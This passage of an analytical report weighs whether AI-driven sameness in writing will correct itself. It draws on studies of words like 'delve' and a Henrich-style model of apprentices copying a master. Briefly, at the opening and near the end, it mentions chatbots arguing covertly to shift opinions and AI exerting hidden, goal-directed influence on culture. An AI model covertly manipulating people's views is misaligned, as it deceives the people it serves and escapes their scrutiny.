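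However, eight weeks of covert argument barely changed opinions, and the evidence that chatbots are slanted is much stronger than the evidence that they have slanted a culture. Some safeguards also require the same powers they are meant to guard against. Simple outside audits don't need those powers and are cheap, so they are worth funding even if the chance of a successful attempt is 1%.

The best starting point also depends on who is choosing. A developer can work on shared quirks this year without anyone's permission, while a legislature can change business models but can't write a better training method. A funder who could support any of these efforts would learn the most, among the neglected options, from a large test of blind selection.

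### Whether culture corrects itself

Perhaps none of these remedies is necessary, because the sameness will correct itself. A style loses its appeal when everyone uses it, and people who want to seem original or sincere then have a reason to write differently. If "delve" makes an essay look machine-made, for example, a student can pick another word.

Cheap production could help. Quillette's *AI and the End of Common Culture* (2026) gives the example of software that costs $10 million to develop and needs a million customers to break even. If development costs a tenth as much, the software needs only a tenth as many customers. Once AI makes creation free, a work needs to appeal to only one person. That would lead to fragmentation, and it would protect variety only if AI filled those niches with different things, since a thousand private songs can still share one chorus structure.

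The best evidence for this view comes from academic writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich et al., 2026) analyzed all 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, and sentence rhythm stayed irregular. Papers began to share more phrasing with one another in 2021, but the amount returned to its historical level in 2026. Words typical of AI, such as "delve", spiked around 2024 and then faded.

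This finding counts against the claim that AI makes all writing more uniform. Papers became denser and harder to read, but that trend began before authors could have used these tools, so Kosch and colleagues think AI accelerated it. The study covers only one field, where reviewers reward originality, and varied vocabulary doesn't guarantee varied ideas.

The decline of "delve" is weaker evidence of self-correction than it looks. Kosch and colleagues cite a study in which several such words became rarer soon after people learned to associate them with AI, which suggests that writers are avoiding them. But newer models may also use these words less, and word counts alone can't show which explanation is right. Writers may also avoid only the best-known examples. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) cites research suggesting that well-known AI words may decline after public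 scrutiny while other words that models use disproportionately keep rising. "Significant" is one of the words that kept rising, and readers who have learned to distrust "delve" may not notice it.

Speech offers a better test, because a new model can't edit what people say aloud. If people are avoiding the words AI overuses, those words should become rarer in conversation too. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that most of them had become moderately more common in unscripted spoken English. It couldn't show that AI was the cause, since models may have picked up words that were already spreading. People may also have begun to avoid these words since the paper appeared in August 2025.

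Self-correction needs some existing variety. Researchers at the University of Southern California warn that unchecked homogenization could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt (Grimmett, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*). *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) draws on a model by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich that helps explain why. In this model, learners usually fall short of the expert they copy, so a skill improves only if a few happen to surpass the expert. That requires a large population and wide variation between learners.

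Suppose 1,000 apprentices copy a master, and their skill averages 2 points below the master's, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best apprentice will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which is 1.2 points better than the master. If AI help halves the variation and leaves the average alone, the best apprentice ends up 0.4 points worse than the master, and the skill declines. But AI may also teach well. If it halves the variation and also cuts the average shortfall to 1 point, the best apprentice ends up 0.6 points better than the master. Whether AI help improves a craft therefore depends on how much it raises the average as well as how much it reduces the variation.

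Self-correction would seem less likely if variety in plots and ideas kept falling for years after readers had learned to recognize AI style. It would also seem less likely if people writing without AI converged on that style, since they were supposed to supply the alternative. A recovery in variety that came only when developers changed their models would also make self-correction doubtful. The view would gain support if unaided speech and writing moved away from AI style while the models stayed the same.

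Self-correction should work best against habits that people can see and dislike, such as an overused word. Couples can't avoid a common wedding toast if they don't know it's common, and a capable propagandist will drop a phrase as soon as people recognize it. The self-correction argument therefore lowers the priority of shared quirks more than that of hidden influence. In the invented scoring, if culture corrected half of the quirks by itself, their midpoint score would fall from 0.15 to 0.075, below the score for goal-directed influence.
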